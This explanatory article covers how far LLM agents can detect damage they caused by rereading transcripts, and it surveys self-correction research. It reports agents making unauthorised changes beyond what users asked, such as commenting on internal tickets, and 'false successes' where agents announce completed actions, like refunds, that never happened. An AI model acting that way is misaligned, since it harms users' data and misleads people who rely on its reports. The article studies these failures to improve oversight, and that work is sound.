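# Self-reflection by language-model agents without fresh observations of the environment

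## What it means for an agent to review its own work

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to generate text) with access to tools such as a shell that runs commands, a database client or a web browser. People use such agents to write software, answer customers and manage calendars, and the agents change files, records and accounts as they work. After a run, an agent can review its work by rereading the record of what it did or by looking at the files and databases again. Rereading takes less work, and researchers have begun to run experiments to test whether it can reveal unintended damage.

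### Agents, transcripts and states

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". A surrounding program, the harness, executes the request and feeds the result back to the model, which makes its next call. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), this loop may run hundreds of times in one session.

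The harness keeps a record as it goes. Almost every agent framework builds it the same way, according to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026): the action goes in word for word, followed by whatever the tool printed. If $C_t$ is the record before step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action and $o_t$ the output that came back, then

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The finished record is the transcript; papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. The environment state is something else: what the files, databases and services actually contain at a given moment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent's announcement that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. No term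 in the formula stands for the state. The state enters the transcript only through $o_t$, and only as much of it as the tool happened to return.

Tools can ignore part of a request without reporting an error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent several versions of one query to a commercial web service, filtering by job seniority and company size. The service returned 28,417 results when the size range was written as "51,200" and 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no size filter. It had ignored the hyphenated filter, but both replies carried the standard HTTP success code and no error field.

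Commands also have effects that don't appear in their output. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that compiles a project containing a malicious dependency. The build script reads the user's private login key and edits their shell configuration, but the command looks like any other build.

The environment can also change while an agent works. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, list some ordinary reasons why the state an agent saw may differ from the state it acts on: copies of a database lag behind the original, a reply times out after the change has gone through, or other people or programs modify the same resource. Security researchers call the resulting gap "time of check to time of use", and *Mind the Gap* (2025) locates it between any two successive actions of an agent.

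Agents notice silent failures, in which an action goes wrong without an error message, less often than failures that produce one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detect failures, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

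### An example: "make clean"

Programmers often build software with a tool called make, which follows rules that the project's author has written in a file, the Makefile. By the convention in GNU's *Standard Targets for Users*, part of the manual for the most common version of make, a rule named "clean" deletes the files that building the program normally creates. Nothing enforces the convention. The sample rule in GNU's *Rules for Cleaning the Directory* is just the delete command, rm, with a list of files after it, and an author can get the list wrong:

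```
clean:
	@rm -f build/*.o src/utils.c
	@echo done
```

The "@" signs matter here. Make normally prints each command before running it, but the manual from GNU explains that a leading "@" suppresses the printing. Now suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the old build files. The tool call and its output look like this:

```
$ make clean
done
```

The agent finishes by reporting that the old build files are gone. That is true, but it has also deleted src/utils.c, a handwritten source file that no build can restore. Such a fault is plausible, since one of the test projects that Zhong and colleagues constructed has a routine build that also deletes src/utils.c and the project's header files.

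A reviewer rereading this transcript sees the user's request, the command, the word "done" and the closing message. It can confirm that the command was a sensible choice and that the tool reported no error, but it cannot discover the loss of src/utils.c, because no line mentions that file. A wary reviewer might still distrust a script it has not read. That would be a good reason to check the files, but the suspicion alone would not reveal the loss. If the agent had opened the Makefile before running it, the transcript would include the rm line, and a careful reviewer could catch it.

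A directory listing gives something different:

```
$ ls src
main.c
```

Anyone who knows the project would see that something is missing, but a reviewer who doesn't would see an ordinary folder with one file in it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reports a case of this problem, in which a reviewer with access only to the state could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In that case the transcript at least contained the rm command. The transcript of the "make clean" run does not, so the listing and the transcript can both look fine.

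### Four kinds of review

A reviewer is whatever judges a finished run. It may be the same agent, another model or an ordinary program. What it can find depends heavily on the information it has.

In **rethinking**, the model reviews its answer using only the task and the answer itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and tested it by having a model answer a question, criticise its answer, then answer again. Models often fail to improve their answers this way. For the "make clean" run, rethinking would mean asking whether "make clean" is generally a good way to clear build files, which it is.

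**Rereading** the transcript differs from rethinking because, although the reviewer still looks at nothing outside the text, the text now includes things the model did not write, much of it tool output. Huang and colleagues class feedback from tools as external, alongside feedback from people and other models. The survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also counts the output of code executors as external information. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that updates a household budget report. The saved report put spending at Amazon at $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved during the run came to $1,832.48. A reviewer can find the mistake from that earlier tool output without querying the account again. Poor results for rethinking therefore do not show that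 rereading is useless. Conversely, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains made with external feedback do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes unaided.

External evidence can still be out of date, because a tool output records what the tool returned at the time of the call. If an agent lists the src folder and then runs "make clean", which deletes utils.c, the listing in the transcript still includes that file. A fresh observation is information read from the environment after the action under review. Rereading the transcript can find a fresh observation only if the agent already made one. For example, if the agent had tried to compile the program after running "make clean", the transcript would include the compiler's error about the missing file.

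**Looking again** means reading the present state of the environment. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes running tests, inspecting the files produced and querying the system as the usual ways command-line agents do this. A check that is too narrow can miss a problem. After running "make clean", for example, an agent might naturally list the build folder, see that it is empty, and move on without checking whether the command also changed anything in src.

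**Comparing** sets the present state against a copy saved before the run. The result is a state diff, a list of what changed, and for the running example it needs only two lines:

```
deleted: build/main.o
deleted: src/utils.c
```

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that gives the agent such a summary after every command. Databases allow the same thing. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates checking programs for agent tasks. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, each checking program receives the messages and the database from before and after the run. This works only if someone saved the earlier copy. Programmers often have one in version control software such as Git, but Zhong and colleagues note that Git misses files outside the project's repository and files that the user has told it to ignore. The reviewer must also still judge whether a change was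 right, because the two deletions above look alike in a diff and can be told apart only by checking the user's request.

### Done, changed, reported

People who ask whether a run "went well" may be asking whether the agent did the task, whether it changed anything else, or whether it reports what it did. A run can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the first two. Its benchmark gives agents office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and defines collateral damage as the set of changes the agent made minus the set the user had authorised:

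$$CD = W \setminus A$$

Here $W$ is the set of successful writes and $A$ the set of permitted ones, including some routine bookkeeping. Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised change. Much of that 12.8% comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted against it. On the clear requests, the share was 4.1%. Every one of these changes appears in the transcript as a tool call, where the benchmark's checking program finds it. This makes them easier to find than the loss of src/utils.c, which happened inside a script.

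The third question concerns the agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a false success when the agent claims to have finished but the environment state shows otherwise, as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund that is not in the database. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the job. Among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, Advani counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures, and 361 runs with unclear closing messages.

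In the "make clean" run, the agent did the task and its closing message is true, but it also destroyed a file. The message leaves this out because the agent didn't notice the loss, and even an honest agent cannot report damage it has not detected. Research on self-review is mostly about how agents find out whether the task was done and what else changed. Whether they report their findings honestly is a separate problem.

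### Measuring what a reviewer catches

Suppose an agent has finished 100 runs and deleted a source file in 10 of them. A reviewer flags 12 runs as bad, but six of those 12 are fine.

The reviewer's recall, the share of bad runs that it flagged, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good runs that it flagged, is 6 out of 90, or about 7%. Neither number is very informative alone, because a reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall. In one of their tests, Sanayei and colleagues subtract the false-alarm rate from the recall, which here would give about 53 percentage points.

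A reviewer's flags are also less reliable when damage is rare. If only 10 runs in 1,000 were bad, the same reviewer would catch 6 of them but also flag about 66 good runs, which is roughly eleven false alarms for every real case.

Many reviewers give a score instead of a yes or no, and recall then depends on the cutoff for calling a run bad. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cutoff. It is the chance that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen bad run as worse than a randomly chosen good one. For example, if two bad runs get badness scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bad run and one good run. The bad run has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

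*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for users. For the model GPT-6 Astra, ratings based on the agent's final reply and the open browser tabs separated completed from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.64. Ratings that also used the resulting state of the site reached 0.78, but they covered only tasks that change the site.

All these measures require someone to know which runs were bad. Researchers usually know because they planted the harm themselves or gave a separate check more access than the reviewer has. Setia and colleagues gave their check an administrator's view of the live environment and a baseline from before the run. Outside a laboratory there is often no such baseline, and damage that nobody has noticed is not counted.

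## What a transcript can and cannot show about the state of the world

In the "make clean" run, a reviewer misses the lost source file because no line of the transcript mentions it. A more capable model would also miss it, as would the same model with an hour to think. This follows from a short argument in probability theory that applies to any reviewer who has only the transcript. The argument doesn't cover damage that leaves evidence in the transcript, which is common, and in one benchmark an ordinary program finds every unauthorised change from the transcript.

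### Two runs with the same transcript

Suppose an agent runs "make clean" in two copies of the project. In one, the Makefile's "clean" rule deletes only the old build files. In the other, it also deletes src/utils.c. Both times, the tool prints "done" and the agent reports that the old build files are gone. The two transcripts are identical, so a reviewer who reads only them has no basis for judging the runs differently.

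Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the general rule as a lemma. If an observer's perception cannot distinguish two inputs, then anything the observer computes from that perception, including a verdict, a self-report or a monitor's warning, must be the same for both. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring programs while they run, gives an example in which an observer can see the event p but not the event e. If p happens three times and e happens alongside the second p, the observer sees p, p, p, just as it would if e had never happened. In the "make clean" run, the deletion of src/utils.c is the unseen event.

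Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a reviewer may give different verdicts on the same text. This randomness doesn't help it distinguish two cases that produce the same observations. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), a paper on verifying changes to long-running agents, proves that each verdict has the same probability in both cases if the random draw is independent of the hidden fact. A reviewer that flags the damaged run 30% of the time also flags the harmless one 30% of the time, so on such runs its recall equals its false-alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5. It follows that a reviewer that never passes a damaged "make clean" run can never pass a harmless one either.

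### The data-processing inequality

Often the transcripts of damaged and harmless runs differ a little, and the damage leaves a trace in some runs but not in others. Information theory covers these cases too. Let $D$ be whether damage occurred, $T$ the transcript, and $R$ the review that a fixed model writes from $T$ alone. The mutual information $I(D;T)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which reading the transcript reduces uncertainty about the damage. It is zero if the transcript is statistically independent of the damage. The data-processing inequality then says

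$$I(D;R) \le I(D;T)$$

In words, the review cannot contain more information about the damage than the transcript did. To see why, split the information that $T$ and $R$ jointly carry about $D$ in two ways:

$$I(D;T) + I(D;R \mid T) = I(D;R) + I(D;T \mid R)$$

The term $I(D;R \mid T)$ measures the information about $D$ that the review adds for someone who already has the transcript. It is zero because the model produced the review using only the transcript and its own random choices. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(D;R)$ is at most $I(D;T)$. The textbook-style introduction *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains that processing can make data easier to work with but cannot "create information out of thin air".

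The word "fixed" matters here. General information about Makefiles may help a model judge how risky a command is, but the model had that information before the run. If someone had also given it information about the bug in this project's Makefile, it would have a source besides the transcript, and the inequality would no longer apply in this form.

When damage only sometimes leaves a trace in the transcript, even a perfect reviewer can't catch all of it without false alarms. Suppose that in 20% of damaged runs the agent later compiles the program and gets an error about the missing file, while the other 80% look just like harmless runs. A perfect reviewer catches the 20%. To catch more, it must flag runs that look harmless, and because it can't tell which of these are damaged, it flags damaged and harmless ones at the same rate. With a false-alarm rate of $f$, its recall is at most $0.2 +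 0.8f$, so accepting 10% false alarms raises recall only from 20% to 28%.

Repeated reflection has the same limit. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the inequality to chains of model output in which each step uses only the text of the previous step. Information about the original evidence can be lost along such a chain but never gained. Shin's main case is debate between copies of one model. In one fact-checking set-up, debate kept 88% of the baseline accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%. With a different method, in which a checker returned to the evidence every round, that score was 98% of the baseline. Shin suggests that the result extends to agents that repeatedly criticise their own work, but did not test this.

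That extension needs some care, because a reviewer that keeps the whole transcript in view has an advantage over Shin's debaters. It can notice a line on a second reading that it missed on the first. But rereading can never give it more information about $D$ than $I(D;T)$.

### The "make clean" run in numbers

Suppose that 5% of "make clean" runs across some collection of projects destroy a file, and that the tool prints "done" either way. (All the figures in this example are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of damage after reading the transcript is

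$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{"done"}) = \frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 1} = 0.05$$

which is where it started.

Now the reviewer lists the source folder. Suppose a file is missing from the listing in 95% of damaged runs and in 1% of harmless ones, where a colleague may have moved it. Out of 10,000 runs, 500 are damaged, and 475 of these show a missing file. Of the 9,500 harmless runs, 95 do. So 475 of the 570 runs with a missing file are damaged, and a missing file raises the probability of damage from 0.05 to about 0.83. The listing is complete in the other 9,430 runs, of which 25 are damaged, so a complete listing lowers the probability to about 0.003.

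The reviewer starts with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The transcript removes none of it, and the listing removes about 0.22 bits on average. The listing is still not conclusive, since one alarm in six is false.

### When longer thinking helps

The inequality sets a ceiling, and a real reviewer may be far below it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, yet is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure only the information that a limited set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors can use:

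$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in the set can reach, first without access to $X$ and then with it. Unlike mutual information, the difference between these two errors can increase when $X$ is processed. For example, decrypting a message raises it from roughly zero to a useful amount.

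A long transcript may contain evidence that a quick reading misses. For example, an agent might move a folder early in a run and, two hundred steps later, delete everything at the folder's new path. The transcript records both steps, and a model that thinks for longer may connect them. Experiments in which reflection improves results therefore don't contradict the inequality.

However, Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information is zero whenever $X$ and $Y$ are independent. In the "make clean" run, the transcript is the same with and without the damage, so extra computation on it cannot reveal whether the damage occurred.

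### Where the evidence of damage lies

How far rereading can go therefore depends on where a run leaves its evidence. Small changes to the "make clean" run produce four cases.

| Where the evidence lies | What happened in the run | Can rereading find the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| In the tool call | The agent itself typed the command that deletes src/utils.c | Yes |
| In an output the agent passed over | The Makefile lacks the "@" sign, so make printed the delete command and the agent ignored it | Yes |
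| In a script the agent read earlier | The agent opened the Makefile before running it | Usually |
| Only in the state | The agent ran "make clean" unread and saw "done" | No |

The inequality rules out detecting the damage only in the bottom row. In the other rows, an agent that doesn't notice the damage has misread the transcript, and better models or prompts might fix this.

*EnvOS* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents whose surroundings change during a task, distinguishes what a server sent, what the agent received and what the agent paid attention to. A server's log may show that a page was sent without showing that the agent received it. A reviewer can still read an output that the agent received but ignored. But if the harness truncates a long output before adding it to the transcript, the reviewer can't recover the missing part from the transcript.

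Scripts are harder still, because the agent has to have opened the right one. Zhong and colleagues test hidden side effects with 11 tasks that vary in how deeply the harmful command is buried. Three use one readable script, three use a Makefile that calls another script, two use chains of three or more steps, and three use compiled programs without source code. An agent that opens only the top file of a chain sees a harmless-looking call to the next one. Even the right file may not be enough, because a script might delete whatever folder a variable names, and the reviewer would then also need the variable's value at that moment.

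Business software provides many examples of damage that is visible only in the state. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and IT requests. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which run automatically when records change. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, so a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. That triggers another workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only success messages. One sample log of an update lists 88 hidden changes across four tables.

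Gupta and colleagues then compared two versions of the record. In one, the agent saw only ordinary tool responses. In the other, it also received an audit log with the old and new value of every changed field. On 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the job without breaking a rule 4% of the time with tool responses alone and 30% of the time with the log. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 2% and 14%. In a separate test that was closer to reviewing, models read 50 prepared runs and had to name the broken rule and the action that broke it. The log raised their accuracy by as much as ten times.

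The log copies part of the state into the transcript without making the model more intelligent, so some damage no longer belongs in the bottom row of the table. But most task runs still failed with the log available, so having the evidence in the transcript does not mean the model will use it.

### What suspicion is worth

A transcript can indicate the risk of damage even when it cannot show whether damage occurred. The 5% in the example above is an average over many projects, and a reviewer may be able to estimate the risk of a particular run more accurately. Suppose half of the runs involve a script the agent never read, with a 9% chance of damage, and half involve a familiar one, with a 1% chance. Among 1,000 runs, the unread scripts would cause 45 of the 50 cases of damage, so a reviewer that flags every run with an unread script would have a recall of 90%.

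It also flags 455 harmless runs, so 91% of its flags are wrong. A flag is therefore nearly useless for judging any particular run, because the reviewer cannot tell the 45 harmful runs from the 455 harmless ones. The flags are quite good for choosing which runs to inspect, since they halve the work and miss only a tenth of the harmful runs. A model reflecting sensibly on the "make clean" run would conclude that the agent ran a deletion script without reading it, and that someone should open the Makefile and list the folders it touches. The inequality does not prevent a model from reaching that conclusion.

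Adding more reviewers has a similar limit. Mahran proves that an extra observer improves a group's judgement only if it can distinguish two cases that nobody else in the group can. A second model may catch a line that the first missed, so a panel can help with long transcripts. But if two different states of the world produce identical transcripts, a panel of any size cannot tell them apart from the transcripts alone, while a single directory listing may be enough.

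### Replaying the transcript

Under some conditions, a transcript can show as much as an inspection of the final state. The clearest case is SABench, the benchmark of office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, because its checking program never inspects a live environment. The program checks for successful writes outside an authorised set. That set contains the writes the user permitted and, as routine bookkeeping, marking an email as read when the agent has also done something else with it, such as replying.

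The program ignores reads and failed calls. For each successful write, it records the tool, the action, the item, the changed fields and whether the change reaches anyone outside the workspace. It then replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting state and checks whether the final state meets the goal. Finally, it compares each write with the authorised set. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models met the goal by replying but caused collateral damage by also commenting on a linked internal ticket.

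Each of the 11 models attempted each of the benchmark's 201 tasks once. Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate across all runs ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was about twice as high when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when the target stood alone or involved outside recipients.

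All of this is consistent with the data-processing inequality. If $s_0$ is the starting state, $W$ the successful writes and $F$ the effect of the tools, the final state is $F(s_0, W)$. Someone who knows $s_0$ and $F$ can work out the final state exactly from the transcript. They can therefore tell whether damage occurred, so the ceiling is at its maximum.

The program also has the list of authorised writes, which a reviewing model has to infer from the user's request. That inference is not easy even for people. Three human raters judged 106 possible writes and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. On the 78 writes where a clear majority emerged, it agreed with the program on 72, and the program was stricter on the other six. SABench therefore shows that the evidence is in the transcript, but it does not measure how often a model would find it by rereading.

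Replay works here because the benchmark's designers control everything. They wrote the whole starting state, and the tools offer 18 listed actions on emails, calendar events and tickets, each with a known effect. Nobody else edits the mailbox during a run. Real systems often lack one or more of these conditions:

- A shell command can run any program, so its effect depends on files that the transcript may never mention. To replay "make clean", a reviewer would need a full copy of the old project, and replaying it would mean running the command again and looking at what happened.
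- Hidden rules can add changes of their own, as they do in ServiceNow.
- A tool may not do what its description says. The web service that silently ignored a company-size filter would defeat a replay based on its documentation.
- Other people and programs may change the same records in the meantime.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* notes that a version for coding agents would have to extract the writes from a diff, that is, from the state. The file system built by Zhong and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping a journal of effects instead of commands. It adds an entry whenever any program deletes, renames or stages a changed file, and a separate tool can later replay the entries to work out the net changes. For the "make clean" run, the journal would include the deletion of src/utils.c, whatever the Makefile printed.

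### Edits that land in the wrong place

The effect of a known tool call can also be unknown if the call refers to something that has moved. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured this with a benchmark of 640 code edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi fixed the correct result in advance, wrote the edit in several common formats, and then changed the original file slightly, for example by inserting a line above the target. Each attempt could succeed, fail silently, or fail cleanly, meaning that the edit does not apply and the agent finds out.

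The results depended heavily on the edit format. Edits that named line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line, and never succeeded. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in undisturbed files, because some files contain several functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced, or the lines around it, never failed silently when matching was strict, but they often failed cleanly. With exact quotation, only 17.6% of edits succeeded on disturbed files. Looser matching raised this to 97.7%, but 2.3% of edits failed silently, rising to 39.3% for edits in several places at once.

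An edit by line number produces the same success message whether or not the lines in the file have shifted. An edit that quotes its target text produces an error if that text isn't there, so the transcript records a small check of the file's state. A reviewer can sometimes detect stale line numbers from the transcript too. If the agent's own earlier edit inserted a line that shifted the others, both edits are in the transcript, and the reviewer can work out that the later one used old numbers. If a colleague or an automatic formatter inserted the line, the evidence is only in the file.

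The 99.1% figure is for files that Althoubi shifted on purpose, so it does not measure how often agents corrupt files in practice. The test on real model output included only nine edits, all valid.

### What a fresh look needs

A fresh observation $O$ adds to the transcript exactly as much as it reveals beyond it:

$$I(D;T,O) = I(D;T) + I(D;O \mid T)$$

The last term can easily be zero. Listing the build folder after "make clean" gives the same result whether or not src/utils.c still exists, so the probability of damage stays at 5%. The agent has to check something that differs between damaged and harmless runs. In the ServiceNow example, opening the equipment record would confirm that the assignment went through, but the evidence of trouble is in the employee's clearance level.

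The inspection must also come after the last action that could have caused the damage, and late enough for the effects to appear. Setia and colleagues report a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, whose effect had not yet shown up when their state reviewer inspected the machine. If the inspection comes too late, a change made by someone else may hide the damage or be mistaken for the agent's. *EnvOS* deals with a related hazard, in which an agent reads a session's location, the location changes, and the agent then makes a booking using the old one.

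Finally, the reviewer needs to know what was there before. The figures of 95% and 1% in the worked example apply to a reviewer who knows which files belong in the folder. Without that knowledge, a reviewer would have the same trouble as the state reviewer in the study by Setia and colleagues, which could not recognise a deletion. The earlier state may be recorded in a saved copy or sometimes in the transcript itself. Suppose the agent had listed the source folder at the start of the run and seen both main.c and utils.c. A reviewer who did not know the folder could find the missing file by comparing that listing with one made afterwards, though neither listing would be enough alone. The comparison would not show that a file had kept its name but lost its contents. To detect that, the reviewer needs the old contents, or at least a checksum, a short code computed from them that almost certainly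 changes when they do.

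## Experiments on self-correction without outside feedback

A model can miss a mistake even when all the evidence is in the text it is reviewing. Researchers have measured how often this happens mainly by testing rethinking, or intrinsic self-correction, which papers often describe as unreliable. *AhaPro* (November 2026), which presents a benchmark of rebus puzzles, still calls it unreliable, citing Huang and colleagues. The claim rests largely on experiments with models from 2023. Later work supports it for some tasks and contradicts it for others, depending mostly on how easily a model can check the answer from the text it has.

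### Answer, critique, revision

An influential early method was a loop that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from three prompts to the same model. The first prompt asks for an answer $y_0$ to a task $x$. The second asks for feedback $f_t$ on the current answer $y_t$, and the third asks for a revision:

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}}, x, y_t) \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{revise}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

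Here $M$ is the model and each $p$ is a prompt with a few worked examples. The revision prompt includes all earlier answers and feedback so the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ends when the answer meets a task-specific criterion or after four rounds.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested models that critiqued and revised their own answers, and scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. For GPT-4, the preference score for replies in a conversation went from 25.4 to 74.6, and the score for writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words went from 15 to 45. Maths scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was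 wrong, which suggests that the models could often fix maths errors but seldom found them on their own.

### Accuracy before and after a second look

Huang and colleagues suspected that some published gains from self-correction came from outside help. Several earlier experiments, including some on Reflexion (a method in which a model writes notes on its failed attempts), had used the correct answers to guide the self-correction loop. If the loop ends as soon as the model gets the right answer, the model can't go on to replace it with a wrong one.

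They therefore ran the loop with and without this stop signal on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). Each model reviewed and revised its answer up to twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With stop signal |
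|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
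| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the stop signal, no model did better on a later answer than on its first. Many of the drops are small. Apart from GPT-3.5's results on the first two sets, each figure comes from only 100 or 200 questions, so a drop of a point or two could be chance. The drops for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are much too large to be chance.

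The gains with the stop signal are also less impressive than they look. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of them wrong. With two more tries, random guessing among the four untried options would fix half of those errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

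They raised two further objections to the earlier results. One is that reviewing an answer takes several calls to the model, which could instead be used to generate independent answers and take a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. On GSM8K, a vote among nine answers from ChatGPT was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model that also used nine responses.

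The other objection is that self-correction may appear to help only because the first prompt was weak. On a task that required writing a sentence containing a given list of words, Madaan and colleagues' correction loop had raised ChatGPT's score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues wrote a more informative first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and the correction loop then lowered the score to 75.1.

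### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues turned objections of this kind into a checklist. To show that a model can correct itself unaided, an experiment must use the same model and the same information for the first answer and the correction, start from the best first answer the researchers can get, and make no use of the correct answers during the process. To show that self-correction is worth using, it must also beat alternatives that use a similar amount of computation, such as majority voting. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring error detection directly, because final accuracy depends on both finding errors and fixing them.

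Their survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no major study that both met the conditions for unaided correction and showed a gain on general tasks from prompting alone. Studies of toxic language, for example, often compared revised text with first drafts from a model that had not been asked to avoid such language. The survey reports that CRITIC, a method in which a model checks its answers with tools such as a code interpreter, succeeded with the tools and failed without them. Models generally revised well once they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

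There were exceptions on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, and checking a proposed solution takes only simple arithmetic.

The wording of the review prompt also matters. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, re-examined GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. Asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model correctly chose "field". When prompted to "find problems" with this answer, it reasoned that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when a neutral prompt asked whether that was the most appropriate answer.

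With neutral prompts and the temperature set to zero, accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% when the model gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% when it gave its reasons first. Most of the collapse to 38.1% therefore seems to be due to the set-up rather than to reviewing in general. But the larger gain is only about seven questions out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues show that reviewing an answer need not reduce accuracy, which is a much weaker result than their paper's title suggests.

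### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to find it, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same false statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message has the knowledge it needs.

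Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

For example, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 15% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. A model that does equally well in both versions has a blind spot of zero.

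The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in longer maths solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The average was 62.8% on logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks.

Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word adds no information about the problem, though it does hint that something is wrong, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections. The 89.3% comes only from replies that contained an error, so it does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

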